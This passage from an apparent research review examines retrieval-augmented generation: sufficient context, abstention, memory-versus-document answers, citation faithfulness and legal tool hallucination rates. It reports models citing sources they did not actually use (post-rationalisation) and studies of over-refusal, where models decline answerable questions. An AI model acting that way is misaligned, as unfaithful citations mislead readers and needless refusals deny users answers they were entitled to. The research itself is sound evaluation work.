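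The definition resembles the "According to P" test of Rashkin and colleagues, which checks a finished statement. Software can apply the definition before the model writes anything, because it requires only the question and the documents. The documents don't have to be correct, so the false report about Madrid is sufficient context for a question about where the 2024 Olympics took place.

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label about 1,450 questions from three standard tests as having sufficient or insufficient context. On 115 cases that people had also labelled, it was right 93 per cent of the time. In one test, Musique, which requires combining two to four facts, 55.4 per cent of the questions had insufficient context, even though the test supplies the passages. Even when the context was sufficient, the models tested generally gave more wrong answers than refusals. Better searching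 would not have fixed these wrong answers, although some were marked wrong only because the document disagreed with the answer key.

The leading models still answered correctly between 35 and 62 per cent of the time when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues examined these cases and found several explanations.

- **Luck.** Some questions had only two possible answers, such as whether the United States would see a total eclipse that year, or which of two bands had more members.
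- **A missing link.** One question asked which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context listed the actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the model had to supply the role from memory.
- **A good guess about the question.** When asked for the spouse of "a cast member" of a film, a model might happen to choose the cast member the question-setter had in mind.
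- **Difficult reasoning.** To count the cyclists who had won three major races in one year, a model had to cross-reference long lists of events and winners.
- **Memory alone.** The model could have answered without any documents.
- **Labelling errors.** The software had misjudged the context or the answer.

Joren and colleagues think memory alone accounts for most of these correct answers. But many remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents, so the context must have helped in some cases even though it wasn't enough to answer the question.

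The rule "answer only from the text" would therefore rightly remove lucky guesses, but it would also remove useful answers like the one about *Claudine's Return*, where the model used the documents to narrow the question and its memory to finish answering it. That answer would fail the attribution test because no passage supports the role, but most people who asked the question would be glad to have it. It would be better still if the model also told them which part came from a source.

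Joren and colleagues therefore advise against refusing to answer whenever the context is insufficient. They propose combining the label for whether the context is sufficient with the model's own confidence.

### Does retrieval make models less willing to decline?

Joren and colleagues also counted how often models declined to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1 per cent of questions without retrieval and 52 per cent with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4 to 31.2 per cent, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100 to 18.6 per cent. The researchers call this drop paradoxical and suggest that any context may make a model more confident.

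These figures are easy to misread because every question had an answer and the documents often contained it, so many of the refusals should have disappeared. Gemini's figure is especially hard to interpret because it declined every question without documents. It wasn't distinguishing what it knew from what it didn't, and its refusal rate could only fall. The more worrying finding is that all the models gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient and they should have declined.

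Those three models have since been replaced, and a test of newer ones suggests the opposite. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) created questions that models could not answer from memory or from the documents. They used the wiki for *Minecraft*, a video game whose makers regularly add new items. The models could search the wiki's pages as they stood on 31 March 2025. 300 questions were about things that appeared on the wiki after that date, and another 700 had answers in the older pages.

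One of the 300 questions was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the older pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond. Given those pages, Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer and that it would need to know whether copper horse armour exists. Qwen3 32B answered that the armour "is not a recognized item in the game" and would therefore provide 0 points. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B made up an answer of 8.

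The researchers counted only replies like Gemma's as correct. They call Qwen's reply a premise denial. The denial sounds careful but is unsupported, because an old set of pages can't show that an item doesn't exist today.

They tested 40 combinations of model and setting: 27 models, 13 of them both with and without "thinking", in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| | Correctly declined unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
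|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search, five passages | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches | 46.4% | 69.3% |

A single search significantly increased correct refusals in 38 of the 40 combinations and did not significantly reduce them in any. The two studies are compatible because Joren and colleagues counted all refusals of questions that had answers, while Thakur and colleagues counted refusals only where declining was right. A list of four kinds of horse armour that leaves out copper also gives a model something definite to cite when it declines, which the question alone does not.

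The benefit shrank when the system did more to find relevant passages. Letting the model request further searches reduced correct refusals by 10 points and barely improved accuracy. For example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube after one search, but after searching again it found a passage about Magma Cubes and used that to answer. Rewriting the search query and reordering the results by relevance also lowered correct refusals for all 12 models tested. Both techniques aim to find passages closer to the question, so when no passage has the answer, the model gets passages that are more easily mistaken for one that does.

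Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, also found that passages on the right subject can mislead a model when they don't support the answer. They gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions it could answer correctly without help, each with one document. When the document was unrelated to the question, the model declined to answer 97.6 per cent of the time and was wrong 0.7 per cent of the time. When the document was on the right subject but didn't support the answer, the model declined 61.8 per cent of the time and was wrong 29.7 per cent of the time.

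The irrelevant documents caused a different problem, since the model could have answered nearly all of these questions from memory. With an irrelevant document in its input, the version of Gemma without instruction tuning (the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) still got 89.4 per cent right, while the instruction-tuned version got 1.7 per cent. The other two models in the study were less affected, but they also lost many answers they could give without a document.

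Other tests show the same trade-off between guessing and declining too much. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 detected every contradiction between documents and declined to answer, while many other models relied on only one document. But Claude also had the highest rate of declining when it should have answered, at 25.9 per cent, compared with 6.5 per cent for GPT-5 and 4.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

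Among the 20 models with public weights in the *Minecraft* test, larger ones gave more accurate answers (a correlation of 0.60), but neither size nor release date was significantly related to correct refusals. Some recent families, such as Qwen3.5, often denied that the item existed. Without retrieval, thinking made 8 of the 13 models significantly worse, mostly because they denied that the item existed instead of admitting they didn't know.

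That last result depends on counting a denial as a failure. When Thakur and colleagues counted denials as refusals, the findings about retrieval held, but those about thinking and release date changed. Their prompt also didn't mention that the game might contain newer items, and including this might have prevented some denials. A single video game is also a narrow basis for conclusions about medicine or law, where a missing rule may matter more and be harder to notice.

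A study of small models by Setiawan found that an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing but not when it was misleading, according to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), whose own results agree. This fits the experiments with planted errors. A false passage still contains an answer, so a model that checks only whether the text has one would not abstain.

### Text and memory in the same answer

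A longer answer can draw on the retrieved text in one part, rely on memory in another, and decline to answer in a third. Stolfo checked long answers sentence by sentence and found that the retrieved passages or the training text supported about 44 per cent of the sentences from Pythia 12B, an early open model. Even in answers that contained a correct fact, neither source supported nearly half of the sentences.

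On two of the three sets of questions, Stolfo skipped the search and gave the models exactly the documents they needed. A substantial share of the sentences were still unsupported, so poor searching can't explain all of this. Beam search, which compares several possible continuations and keeps the most probable, left fewer unsupported sentences than sampling tokens at random.

Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, looked for the mixture by splitting the question instead of the answer. They broke 4,500 questions into about 35,000 facets, smaller questions that someone could check separately. The models were GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 8B, all small and now old. Each model answered every facet three times: from the retrieved passages only, from the passages and memory together, and from memory alone. The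 researchers then labelled each facet according to which of these attempts succeeded and which failed.

| What happened | Medical questions | General questions (HotpotQA) |
|---|---|---|
| The search found nothing relevant | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Passages were on topic but contradicted or did not support the answer | 7.5% | 0.7% |
| "Overridden": failed with passages only, succeeded when memory was allowed | 28.4% | 42.3% |
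| The passages corrected an error from memory | 38.1% | 37.6% |
| All three answers were right | 19.0% | 13.6% |

Elchafei and colleagues conclude that models ignore relevant evidence far more often than the search fails to find it. But the label "overridden" probably covers two different things. In their main example, the question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, a college football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The model gave no answer to either facet of the question when limited to the passages, but it correctly named Billy Vessels when allowed to use memory.

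The passages closely matched the subject of the first facet, with a similarity of 0.82, but their score for supporting the answer was 0.00 on a scale from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (full support). If that score is right, the model declined when the passages were insufficient and filled the gap when it was allowed to, as happened with *Claudine's Return*, rather than overriding anything. Some of these "overridden" facets are therefore failures of retrieval, because a search can find the right subject without finding the answer.

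Strict grounding can lower a model's scores considerably. On complex medical questions, Gemini's answers scored 0.176 for overlap with the reference answers when it used only the passages, 0.340 when it used only memory and 0.357 when it used both. But this measure, like most of the tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, gives a refusal no more credit than a wrong answer. Combining memory with passages could also make an answer worse. Asked about the national descent of an Ottoman grand vizier, GPT-4o mini gave the expected answer, "Serb", from memory alone, but answered "Bosnian" when it also had the passages.

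Yeh and Li looked for the same mixing inside the model. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers for every token. The last layer's list for the prompt's last token determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer. Yeh and Li compared these lists with and without a retrieved document.

An irrelevant document changed the final list a great deal, and the larger the change, the more likely the model was to decline to answer. A relevant document changed it surprisingly little, even for questions the model could not answer alone. The lists with and without a relevant document differed greatly in the earlier layers but became more similar towards the end. Yeh and Li take this as evidence that the later layers favour parametric memory and weaken the influence of the text.

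The model's answers are more encouraging. With a relevant document, Gemma correctly answered 65.2 per cent of the trivia questions that it had got wrong alone, so the documents clearly affected its answers. Two prompts that both lead to a confident answer may look alike compared with one that leads to a refusal, even if the answers are different. Gemma still answered 27.8 per cent of these questions wrongly with a relevant document, which is a concern. However, "relevant" here includes documents with only part of the answer, so some of these errors may again come from insufficient context.

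A developer may not be able to push a model reliably towards its sources by adjusting individual attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Earlier researchers found heads that seemed to favour either the source text or the model's memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work by Li and colleagues in which these heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict between text and memory changed slightly.

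An answer can be well supported in one clause and invented in the next, which is a practical difficulty for readers. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* tests questions that the documents only partly cover, where a model should answer some parts and decline others. Suppose someone asks who kept the Carrow Point light in 1900 and whom she took over from. The passage names Edith Marr but not her predecessor, so a good answer would give Marr's name and say that the passage doesn't mention who came before her. A test that gives the whole answer a single mark can't distinguish this answer from a refusal that leaves out Marr, or from an answer that names her correctly but invents a father as her predecessor.

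## Do citations show where an answer came from?

When an answer mixes retrieved text with the model's memory, citations show which parts were retrieved only if the model cites a document because it took the statement from there. A model may also post-rationalise, citing a document that merely agrees with an answer it already had.

### Support and origin

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, separate two properties that earlier work had often treated as one. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the claim. To be faithful, it has to meet three conditions:

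- The document is one of those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the claim.
- The document had a causal effect on the claim.

In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". One retrieved document says Berlin is the capital, and another says Berlin has the best night-life. If the model takes its answer from the document about the capital and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model answers from memory and then cites the document about the capital because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If it answers from memory and cites the night-life document because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful.

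The faithful answer and the correct but unfaithful one are identical, including the citation number, so comparing the answer with the document can't tell them apart.

The causal condition is also hard to apply when the model's memory and the document would each be enough to produce the answer. Suppose both would lead it to answer "Berlin". Without the document, the model would still give that answer from memory, which suggests that the document had no effect. But the model would also give it after reading the document if it had no memory of Berlin, so memory seems to have had no effect either.

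Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is abstract and propose two practical tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or find support for it elsewhere. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, the citations should stay the same. They ran the second test and left the first to future work.

### Citing during and after writing

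Some systems write the whole answer without citations and then run a new search for documents that support each statement. Wallat and colleagues call these citations "unfaithful to the model by design". The answer is already written when the search runs, so the results can't have shaped it. The search may return a document that the model did use, but the system can't detect this.

In other systems, the model writes the citations as part of the answer. These citations may be faithful, because the model has the documents in its input when it writes both the statement and the citation. But this isn't guaranteed, because the model generates a citation number like any other token. It writes "[1]" when "[1]" is probable at that point, whether or not the statement came from that source.

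Some methods add citations afterwards based on how the model wrote the answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes methods that trace a finished statement to its sources using the model's attention patterns or hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes for each token). These methods need extra computation and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared citing sources while writing an answer with adding citations afterward, using four test datasets, in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*. They found a trade-off between how much of an answer had citations and how often those citations were correct. Retrieval mattered most to quality under both approaches. Developers could use these results to choose the method with more correct citations, but the results don't show which method's citations more faithfully reflect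 where an answer came from.

### Four words in the wrong passage

Wallat and colleagues' test involves planting a piece of the model's own answer in a document that doesn't support it. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, give a clear example from their own version of the test, which used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model from 2024.

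The model was asked who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight* and given five numbered passages. The prompt required it to use only those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. The model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited passage [1], an extract from an article on Ledger that includes this fact.

Software then copied four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage [4], a plot summary of a Batman television episode that had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When the model received the question again with this altered passage, it gave the same answer but cited [4]. The article on Ledger was still there, unchanged, as passage [1].

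Wallat and colleagues had run the original test on a compressed version of Command-R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They used 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The planted phrases were usually about four tokens long. In one case, the model had correctly named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films, citing two documents. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and the model then cited that passage as well as the original two.

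| Where the researchers planted the phrase | Answers that repeated the statement | Of these, cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| A document retrieved for a different question | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A document the model had judged relevant but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A document the model had cited for a different statement | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The summary of their paper says that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is how often Command-R+ cited a document after someone had planted a phrase in it, under the condition that had the largest effect, and not a share of the citations the model produces in ordinary use. It also excludes the 30 to 37 per cent of cases in which the original statement didn't reappear in the new answer.

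Command-R+ could also cite any number of documents per statement, and cited three on average. It could therefore add the altered document without dropping a real source, as it did with the Nixon speech. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence, so in their version the altered passage had to replace the original.

### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Khan and Bhuyan also added a control. A model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they calculate

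effect of planting = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

The second term is zero by construction for a retrieved passage that the answer had not cited. Removing the four words restores the original input exactly, and the software always chose the most probable token, so the model would repeat its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for the sentence in question. Khan and Bhuyan checked their records and found only six exceptions, all from answers that repeated a sentence.

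The control was necessary when the swapped-in passage came from a different question, because the unfamiliar passage might attract a citation by itself. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases. The table shows the effect of planting for both kinds of passage.

| Set of questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from a different question |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
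| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

The rate for RAGTruth is much lower than the others. Its passages come from ordinary web pages and its answers are longer, but Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which of these matters. They advise against quoting a rate from one set of questions as if it described the model in general.

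The control mattered most in a variant where the raw rate was between 79 and 90 per cent. In this variant, the software planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence, then checked whether the new answer cited that passage anywhere. If passage [2] supports a sentence about the film's director, and the software adds words from the sentence about the Joker to it, the new answer will probably still cite [2] for the director. The test counts that citation as an effect of the planted words.

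The software chose only passages that the answer already cited, so the rate in this variant is 100 per cent with nothing planted, and planting could only lower it. The rate fell by 10 to 21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan looked only at the sentence the words came from, the effect was positive again, at 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55 per cent for similar documents doesn't have this flaw, because they checked the citation for the particular statement.

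### What a moved citation shows

Both teams interpret a moved citation as post-rationalisation. In the Ledger case, only four words changed between the two runs, so those words must have moved the citation. The model's choice of source depended on surface wording, not only on which passage states the fact.

The answer could still have come from the article rather than from the model's memory. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the article both times, then chosen the citation separately by looking for similar words. The test can't rule this out, because both the article and the model's memory were available in both runs.

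Wallat and colleagues gave the model one of the altered documents alone to confirm that these documents didn't contain the claims. The model repeated its original statement only 14 to 21 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 to 40 per cent when it had documents it had originally cited. If most of the answers had come from memory, we might expect the model to repeat them more often than that with no useful document.

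This is weak evidence, though. Yeh and Li found that an irrelevant document can make a model decline a question it could otherwise answer. The low rate with the original documents also suggests that small changes to the input often altered the answer's wording.

Khan and Bhuyan also raise the possibility that the model was doing what the prompt asked, which was to answer from the passages. After planting, the altered passage did contain the words of the answer. The plot summary was about the Joker and now ended with "Heath Ledger plays the". A person in a hurry might take that for a truncated cast note too. They have not checked by hand how many cases are like this.

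Their results suggest that the subject of the passage matters as well as the wording. Planting worked better in passages retrieved for the same question, whereas it should work equally well in any passage if the model matched only words. Some of those passages may have come close to supporting the claim. For 37 per cent of the Natural Questions items, all five passages came from a single document, so the altered passage was often already about the right person or event.

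A citation that stays in place isn't necessarily faithful either. A model could answer from memory and then find the right passage by looking for the most similar wording, since a passage that states a fact usually shares words with a sentence that states it. Khan and Bhuyan measured how easily a citation moves. They conclude that roughly one citation in seven on Wikipedia questions is unfaithful, but the true share could be higher or lower.

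### Changing the fact

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran the test that Wallat and colleagues had left for later. They chose a value, most often a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model gave the false value, it had used the passages. If it repeated the original value, which was no longer in any passage, they counted the claim as coming from memory.

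For example, researchers changed the date of *Smokey and the Bandit* in the passages from 1977 to 1952, but Qwen2.5-7B still wrote 1977 and cited three of the passages. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, the same model wrote that Apple released it on 29 June 1967, which is an absurd answer with faithful citations.

The researchers tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 and one Llama model on 800 factual questions. The share of claims from memory rose from 1.2 per cent in the smallest Qwen model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3 per cent in the largest (14 billion). Llama-3.1-8B had the highest share, at 15.7 per cent, so size isn't the only factor. They discarded about a fifth of the cases because the new answer gave neither value.

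The rate also depended on how far they moved the date.

| Distance of the false date from the true one | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

Some of what the test counts as reliance on memory is therefore good judgement. A model that does not move a film's date back by 150 years may have processed the passages but rejected them as implausible. For this reason, Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest change as the fairest test. In about a quarter of cases, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false date but flagged it as doubtful. For example, when the passages gave 2029 as the year the last season of *Jersey Shore* aired, it repeated the date but warned that its sources might be wrong. The test counts all these answers as using the passages.

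An earlier version of the test gave much higher rates because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. If a passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" had 2029 in its text, a model that took 2016 from the title appeared to be using its memory. Correcting this cut the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

These rates are lower than those of Wallat and colleagues partly because the tests measure different things. Planting a phrase tests whether a citation will move to a passage that doesn't support the claim, while changing a fact tests whether the answer depends on the passages. A model could do badly on one test and well on the other.

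The study also shows that a model does not always answer from memory when it can. Without any passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right value for 220 of the claims. When the passages gave a false value, it followed them in 191 of these cases and kept its own answer in 29. By this measure, even if a model can name Berlin as the capital of Germany from memory, it may still be taking the answer from the document.

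### Why it is hard to catch

When the models answered from memory, they still cited the passages. In the four larger models, between 89 and 100 per cent of claims from memory had a citation, about the same as for claims from the passages. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about where a claim came from if its citation is missing. Wallat and colleagues suggest that a model should leave out the citation for claims from memory or list "model memory" as the source, but this requires a way to detect those claims.

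Abbas and colleagues tried four programs that check whether a passage supports a statement. None was reliably better than chance at identifying claims the model had made from memory. They argue that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the citation passes the check. That reasoning is sound for ordinary documents, but in this experiment the cited passages contradicted the claims, and a careful person comparing 1977 with 1952 would have noticed. The result therefore also reflects how poorly these programs handle numbers.

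A better method compares the model's token probabilities at the disputed value with and without the passages. If the model assigns the value a high probability without them, the claim is more likely to come from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this method scored 0.79 on average. Removing one passage at a time scored lower, between 0.54 and 0.67, partly because another passage or the model's memory can often supply the same value.

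Even the better method isn't accurate enough to use for warnings. Let p be the share of flagged claims that really come from memory, and suppose that missing such a claim is c times as bad as flagging a sound one. Flagging is worthwhile on average only if

p × c − (1 − p) > 0, which means p > 1/(1 + c)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, flagging helps only when more than half of the flags are right, and the best result was 45 per cent. If missing a claim is three times as bad as a wrong flag, a quarter is enough, and flagging helps for some of the models. Many flags are wrong because the method detects facts a model could have produced without the passage, and models often take such facts from the passage anyway.

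### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss discovered Llama-3.1-8B's reliance on matching names through activation patching, which compares two runs of the model on the same question. In one, the document says that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asks for the capital of Uganda. In the other, the document states an unrelated fact. The researchers copy some of the numbers that the model computes in one run into the other, and measure how this changes its preference for an opening bracket, which starts a citation, over a full stop. The score is

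(patched − unrelated) / (relevant − unrelated)

where each term is the strength of that preference. If the preference is 4 with the relevant document, −4 with the unrelated one and 0 after patching, the score is 4/8, or 0.5, and the copied numbers account for half of the difference.

Both runs use the same question, but the numbers the model computes at the word "Uganda" in that question depend on whether the document also mentioned Uganda. Copying these numbers alone from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation. The signal then passes through many components in the middle layers. Disrupting one attention head removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but restoring a single component usually recovered only 10 to 30 per cent. Van Dort and Heuss infer that several conditions must all hold before the model cites.

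The researchers expected that if the citation was faithful, the model's representation of the answer, "Kampala", would be central to the decision. It wasn't among the places that most affected the decision, and they use this as part of their argument that citing and answering can be separate processes.

The relevant document in this experiment allowed the model both to match the name "Uganda" and to find the answer. A document about Uganda that didn't name its capital would help to separate the two. The researchers also didn't trace how the model produced "Kampala", so they can't say how far the two processes overlap.

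They then tried steering the model by strengthening or weakening the components they had identified. Multiplying the output of some by 1.2 restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, with little effect on the answers. Multiplying others by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. But across the full set of questions, strengthening the components also slightly increased citations to irrelevant documents, and weakening them reduced both good and bad citations. The adjustment seems mainly to control how readily the model cites.

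*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), another study of model internals, argues against assuming that a model's memory makes its citations worse. The researchers had two small Llama models write long reports from up to 15 documents. Another model judged 107 of the larger Llama's 572 citations to be unsupported. The researchers measured activity in the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that hold much of a model's stored knowledge, as a model wrote each citation.

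The activity linked to memory was consistently stronger for correct citations than for bad ones, the opposite of what we would expect if bad citations came from relying too much on memory. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model may be using its memory to confirm the text it is given. Their test concerns whether citations are correct, not whether they are faithful, and the strength of the activity measures memory use only indirectly. Still, a filter that rejected citations whenever memory was active would probably remove many correct ones.

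### Rewarding right answers

Better training might improve citations as well as answers. Many search agents, which are models that search, read and answer over several turns, are now trained with reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Software rewards the agent when its final answer matches a reference answer. Khan and Bhuyan tested three such agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, all trained from the Qwen model used in their main experiment.

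None of the agents was significantly less likely than the original model to follow the planted words. Across the four sets of questions, Search-R1's rates ranged from 1.2 percentage points lower to 4.3 higher, and ReSearch's from 1.6 lower to 0.8 higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. R-Search's rates were higher on all four sets, but significantly so only on RAGTruth, where the rate rose from 2.9 to 5.9 per cent.

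Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward. An agent that finds the right answer but cites the wrong passage still receives the full reward, so training does not correct the citation. R-Search also earned rewards for steps in its search, but not for its citations.

The experiment could reliably detect only changes of about 7 points, enough to halve the rate on Natural Questions, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers turned off the agents' own searching and gave every model the same five passages. This was an unfamiliar situation for the agents, and Search-R1 declined to answer 52 per cent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 per cent for the original model. Agents that choose their own sources might cite them differently.

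Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This would need no human or AI judge. But their software always plants the words at the end of a passage, so an agent could learn to ignore the ends of passages without becoming any more faithful. Varying the position, which they suggest for the test itself, would help. Nobody has yet reported training a model this way.

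### When a correct citation is enough

A reader may not need to know where the model got its answer. If the cited page says that Berlin is the capital of Germany, it confirms the answer even if the model got it elsewhere. People also add citations afterward, as when a doctor writes down a dose from memory and then looks up a reference to put beside it.

In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative sources, which support a statement, from contributive sources, which helped to cause it. They use "contributive" for documents in a model's training data, but the distinction works equally well for retrieved documents. A source that corroborates a sentence would still do so if a different model had written it. They say that answering questions and checking facts require only corroboration.

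That seems right for people who read the source. But Ding and colleagues found that many don't, and those people are trusting the process that produced the citation. If a model cites by matching names and wording, its citations will tend to be correct when its memory agrees with the documents, and are more likely to fail when its memory is out of date, which is when retrieval should be most useful.

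A correct citation can mislead even a careful reader if the documents disagree. Suppose a search returns two studies of a drug, an older one that found a benefit and a newer one that found none. A model that learned the older view in training might write that the drug works and cite the older study. A reader who opens the link will find the reported benefit, but no hint that the other study exists. This is plausible because Xie and colleagues found that models given mixed evidence favoured the part that agreed with what they had learned in training.

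Faithfulness also matters to whoever maintains the system. For example, a shop that has always allowed refunds within 30 days might have a chatbot that correctly cites its refund page. The shop then changes the limit to 14 days and updates the page. If the chatbot was taking its answer from the page, its answer will change too, but if it was relying on the old policy it learned in training, it may keep telling customers they have 30 days while linking to the updated page. Checking the citations for correctness before the change would not have revealed this problem, because they were all correct.

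Some work requires knowing both which sources support an answer and which sources the model drew on to write it. Worledge and colleagues describe a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs to confirm that the contract complies with local law and wants to know whether the model borrowed its wording from contracts written for another state. They give debugging as another example, because knowing that a claim is false doesn't tell a developer which document to fix.

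A doctor who checks a reference after writing a prescription is reassuring only because a good doctor would change the dose if the reference gave a different one. A developer can test whether a model would do the same by changing facts in a sample of documents, as Abbas and colleagues did, and counting how often its answers change to match. This count measures how much the system's answers depend on its sources, but not whether any particular citation is faithful.

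## How often systems that use retrieval are wrong in law, search and health

To measure how often people get false answers from a system, researchers ask working systems questions and check the answers. Changing a fact in a document can show whether a system depends on its sources, but not how often it is wrong. The reported error rates run from 1.2 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Some of that spread reflects real differences between systems, but much of it depends on whether researchers count individual claims or whole answers, and whether they count unsupported statements as errors or only false ones.

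### Three legal research tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly in advance, so that they could not pick the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general research questions, including some from a bar exam course, 70 concerned law that varies between courts or has changed over time, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. One of the false-premise questions asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

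The researchers gave the questions to Lexis+ AI, two Thomson Reuters tools and GPT-4 without retrieval, and graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Another grader, using only the written rules, agreed with the original grades on 85.4 per cent of a sample of 48 answers.

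| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 20% | 62% | about 17% | about 45% |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three tools did better than that across the whole set, but the last column of the table, calculated from the others, qualifies this result for the two Thomson Reuters tools. Much of their advantage came from answering less often, since Magesh and colleagues found that their direct answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

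That still helps, since a lawyer is better off with no answer than a false one. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the researchers had told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Only Lexis+ AI clearly gave more reliable answers as well as fewer false ones.

The errors also differed from tool to tool. Poor searching contributed to 47 per cent of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers and mistakes in reasoning to 28 per cent, though an answer could have several causes. For Westlaw the figures were 20 and 61 per cent, so it more often found useful documents but drew the wrong conclusions from them. One Westlaw answer cited a US Supreme Court case, *Robers v. United States*, for the opposite of what the court had decided. Another said that Nebraska's Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which no state court can do. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law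 against sleeping on state land as though it were in force, and cited the case in which the state's highest court had struck it down.

Westlaw sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing anything. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and omits any case that Westlaw flags as bad law. If so, this safeguard leaves the claims most likely to be false without a citation, which makes them the hardest to check.

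Courts also still receive material that AI invented outright. LLRX reports that by February 2026, lawyers or people representing themselves had submitted AI hallucinations in nearly 1,000 documented cases. That count can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a problem. It probably also misses most errors like the ones above, which are harder for a court to spot than outright inventions.

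### The argument over the method

The first version of the study left out Westlaw's research tool and covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches guides and articles instead of case law. LawNext called this a comparison of apples and oranges, and Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not intended for primary legal research. Greg Lambert, who runs knowledge services at a law firm, tried one of the study's example questions on the Westlaw tool, and it corrected the question's false assumption that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the ruling on same-sex marriage.

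Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to its Westlaw tool. The company then granted access. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that the tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as Lexis+ AI. But it accurately answered about twice as many questions as Ask Practical Law AI had.

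Jeffrey Pfeifer, chief product officer of LexisNexis, told LawNext that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination and that the researchers had defined the term more broadly. He also said that a newer version of Lexis+ AI, released in late April 2024, dealt with many of the problems. Magesh and colleagues accept that their results don't cover that version.

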